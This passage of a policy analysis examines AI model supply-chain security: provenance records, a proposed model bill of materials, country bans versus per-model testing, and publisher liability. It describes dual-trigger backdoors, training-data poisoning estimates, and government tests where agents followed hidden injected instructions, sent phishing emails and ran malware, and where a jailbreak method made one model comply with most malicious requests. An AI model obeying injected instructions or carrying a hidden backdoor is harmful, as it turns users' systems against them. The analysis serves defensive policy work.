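In *AI Supply Chain Security*, Campbell (2026) argues that NIST's documents acknowledge supply-chain risk but don't define a structure for recording or verifying a model's lineage, much the same complaint the Coalition made about industry texts. As a result, he says, organisations can't establish whether training data came from trusted sources or whether someone has tampered with a model.

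NIST extended its Secure Software Development Framework to models, weights and training data in July 2024, through SP 800-218A. In his paper 20 months later, Campbell writes that the framework doesn't extend to AI-specific artifacts such as checkpoints and fine-tuning data, which is true only of the original 2022 document. He includes SP 800-218A in his bibliography but never discusses it. CycloneDX and SPDX also now have fields for AI, though he claims they don't capture dataset lineage or training settings.

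SP 800-218A recommends provenance records but doesn't list the fields they need or explain how a user would verify a publisher's account. NIST has supported a more definite approach in manufacturing. In September 2026 it completed a framework for tracing goods that uses secure digital links to let suppliers verify products without revealing trade secrets. NIST's *Finalized Manufacturing Supply Chain Traceability Meta-Framework* (2026) bulletin acknowledges that organisations using SP 800-53 "struggle to obtain the pedigree and provenance needed to meet those objectives." If manufacturers struggle with this, adding a provenance control to the AI overlays won't by itself produce the records for models.

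Campbell proposes a "model bill of materials" with seven parts:

- the model's name, version, architecture and owner
- the pre-training datasets, with their sources and hashes
- the earlier models it depends on, with their signatures and known vulnerabilities
- the data, settings, scripts and random seeds used in fine-tuning
- the hardware and software used in training
- the packaging for deployment
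- quantum-resistant signatures and certificates for the whole record

This would be a good record of DeepSeek's fine-tune. It would work less well for bartowski's copy, because the packaging section covers file formats and containers but not an importance matrix, the number format of each tensor or the converter's compiler settings. Someone converting a model could complete all seven parts without giving others enough information to rebuild the file.

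The proposal also includes a five-level maturity model for organisations. Level 1 has no formal controls. Level 2 has partial records and inconsistent signatures. Level 3 has complete records, conventional signatures on every model and automatic checks. Level 4 adds quantum-resistant signatures throughout. Level 5 adds continuous verification while models are in use.

Campbell measures progress largely by coverage, such as the percentage of models with complete records or signatures, so a company could score 100% with false records. The levels also give quantum-resistant signatures too much weight. An organisation that rebuilt and thoroughly tested every quantized copy would stay at level 3 if it used conventional signatures. Another could reach level 4 by putting quantum-resistant signatures on unverified claims, even though a stronger signature doesn't make a claim true.

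He accepts that nobody has tested the framework in practice and that it depends on suppliers disclosing enough. Where they don't, he suggests that users may have to create "best-effort provenance records through reverse-engineering and internal attestation." This is risky because a later reader might mistake a signed guess about DeepSeek's training data for evidence. The company could honestly sign a statement of when it downloaded the file and what it found, but the record should clearly separate those observations from anything the company inferred.

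Banerjee and Aarne of the think tank IAPS propose voluntary NIST standards that grade security in three levels, based on the attacker that a developer should be able to withstand. The lowest level protects against about ten experienced people with up to $1 million, and the highest against a state operation with 1,000 people and close to $1 billion. The standards would cover data provenance, model fingerprints, access controls and checks on the integrity of weights. A customer could learn more from these levels than from a percentage of completed forms. But the proposal covers only the most advanced models, so it would exclude most of the eight-billion-weight models that companies download.

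### Excluding models by country or developer

Some governments avoid the problem of incomplete records by banning certain developers. The American defence act directs the Pentagon to remove from its systems any AI made by DeepSeek or High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it. The ban also covers certain other developers linked to China and other adversary countries, and restricts what contractors may use in defence work. It allows exceptions for purposes such as research. Australia banned DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from government devices in February 2025.

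The best argument for exclusion is that testing can't rule out a well-hidden backdoor. IAPS describes a backdoor that needs two triggers at once, such as signs of an American codebase and the name of a particular company. A laboratory that didn't test both together would never see the behaviour. If a hostile government can pressure a developer, an intelligence agency may reasonably decide that no test results would justify using the model. Exclusion is also easy to apply when a model's origin is clear, since the decision comes before anyone downloads it.

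Exclusion makes more sense for some risks than for others. When someone uses DeepSeek's app, their questions go to DeepSeek, so banning the app protects confidential information. Weights running on a company's own servers don't send anything to the publisher by themselves, so the remaining concern is what the model has learned to do, and country of origin is weak evidence about that.

A ban also depends on knowing a model's ancestry, which the frameworks and laws fail to establish. The model in the running example passed from an American developer to a Chinese one, and then to an account whose owner's country the company may not know. A rule against DeepSeek would presumably exclude it. It is less clear how a ban would treat Rakuten AI 3.0 or HUMAIN M3, whose Chinese origins came to light only because the publishers had left obvious clues. Lineage tests on the weights could expose some less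 obvious cases, but they would miss a new model trained from scratch on a banned model's answers.

Buying from a friendly country also doesn't protect a user from documents that a foreign attacker has planted in the training data, and a ban on Chinese models wouldn't reduce the number of those documents. IAPS calculates that if a filter removed 99.9% of the poisoned text, an attacker would need about 287 million poisoned tokens to backdoor a model trained on 100 trillion, or 0.00029% of the data. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the 250-document result of Souly and colleagues holds for models hundreds of times larger than any they tested.

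### Testing each model

The alternative is to test every model the same way, wherever it comes from. The American government does this through NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of several DeepSeek and American models. It built agents on the models and gave them tasks in a simulated environment that contained hidden malicious instructions. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents using the leading American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

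When CAISI used a common method of getting past safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

A company learns from these results that it shouldn't let the model read untrusted email while the model has access to passwords, and the developer learns what to fix. The company could discover the same weakness in a model from any country. A ban gives neither the company nor the developer this information, and a banned developer has less reason to improve.

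The evaluation found weak safeguards and political bias, which are different from deliberate tampering. None of its tests was designed to find a secret trigger. IAPS considers systematic political bias the least worrying kind of subversion because ordinary evaluations can detect it fairly easily, but it thinks tests of a model's answers are unlikely to find backdoors or secret loyalties. Examining the weights as well would improve the chances of finding them, within the limits described in "Checking the weights for backdoors". IAPS also recommends assuming that some compromised models will pass, restricting what a model can do once it is in use, and monitoring it.

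Government testers such as CAISI can evaluate DeepSeek's main releases, but not every fine-tuned or quantized copy made from them. The company would still need to repeat the important tests on the file it runs, as the British code advises.

For weapons and intelligence systems, excluding models by country is a reasonable first filter, provided that the remaining models are still tested. A rule based only on country would be a poor choice for most companies. It would have done little to stop the malicious files found on Hugging Face in late 2026, which came from little-known accounts rather than major national developers. A company would gain more by refusing any model whose immediate source it can't verify and testing the ones it accepts.

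### Publishers who have no contract with the user

Most official advice assumes that somebody can make demands of the supplier. NIST suggests that the parties agree on who is responsible for each security practice and how each party will attest to having done its part. The company in the running example has no agreement with Meta, DeepSeek or bartowski beyond the licences on their files. It could ask bartowski for build settings, but bartowski would have no obligation to reply.

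European law doesn't fill this gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a publisher's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Quantization uses a tiny fraction of that. The Cyber Resilience Act also exempts most free software that people share without making money from it. These limits make sense because a volunteer who faced fines for incomplete paperwork would probably stop uploading models, and users would lose many harmless ones.

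The laws instead put the burden on whoever turns the model into a product. A manufacturer that uses a free component must exercise due diligence, even though the component's author has no duties. This could indirectly influence publishers if manufacturers started choosing models with signatures and good records. But a small manufacturer can't investigate DeepSeek's training, and a thousand manufacturers using the same file would each have to repeat whatever checks are possible.

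Hubs are in a better position to enforce the record-keeping described in "Tracing a model through fine-tuning and quantization", because every uploader has already accepted their terms of service. They would not need a new law or a separate contract with each user. None of the official texts discussed here requires or recommends that hubs do this.
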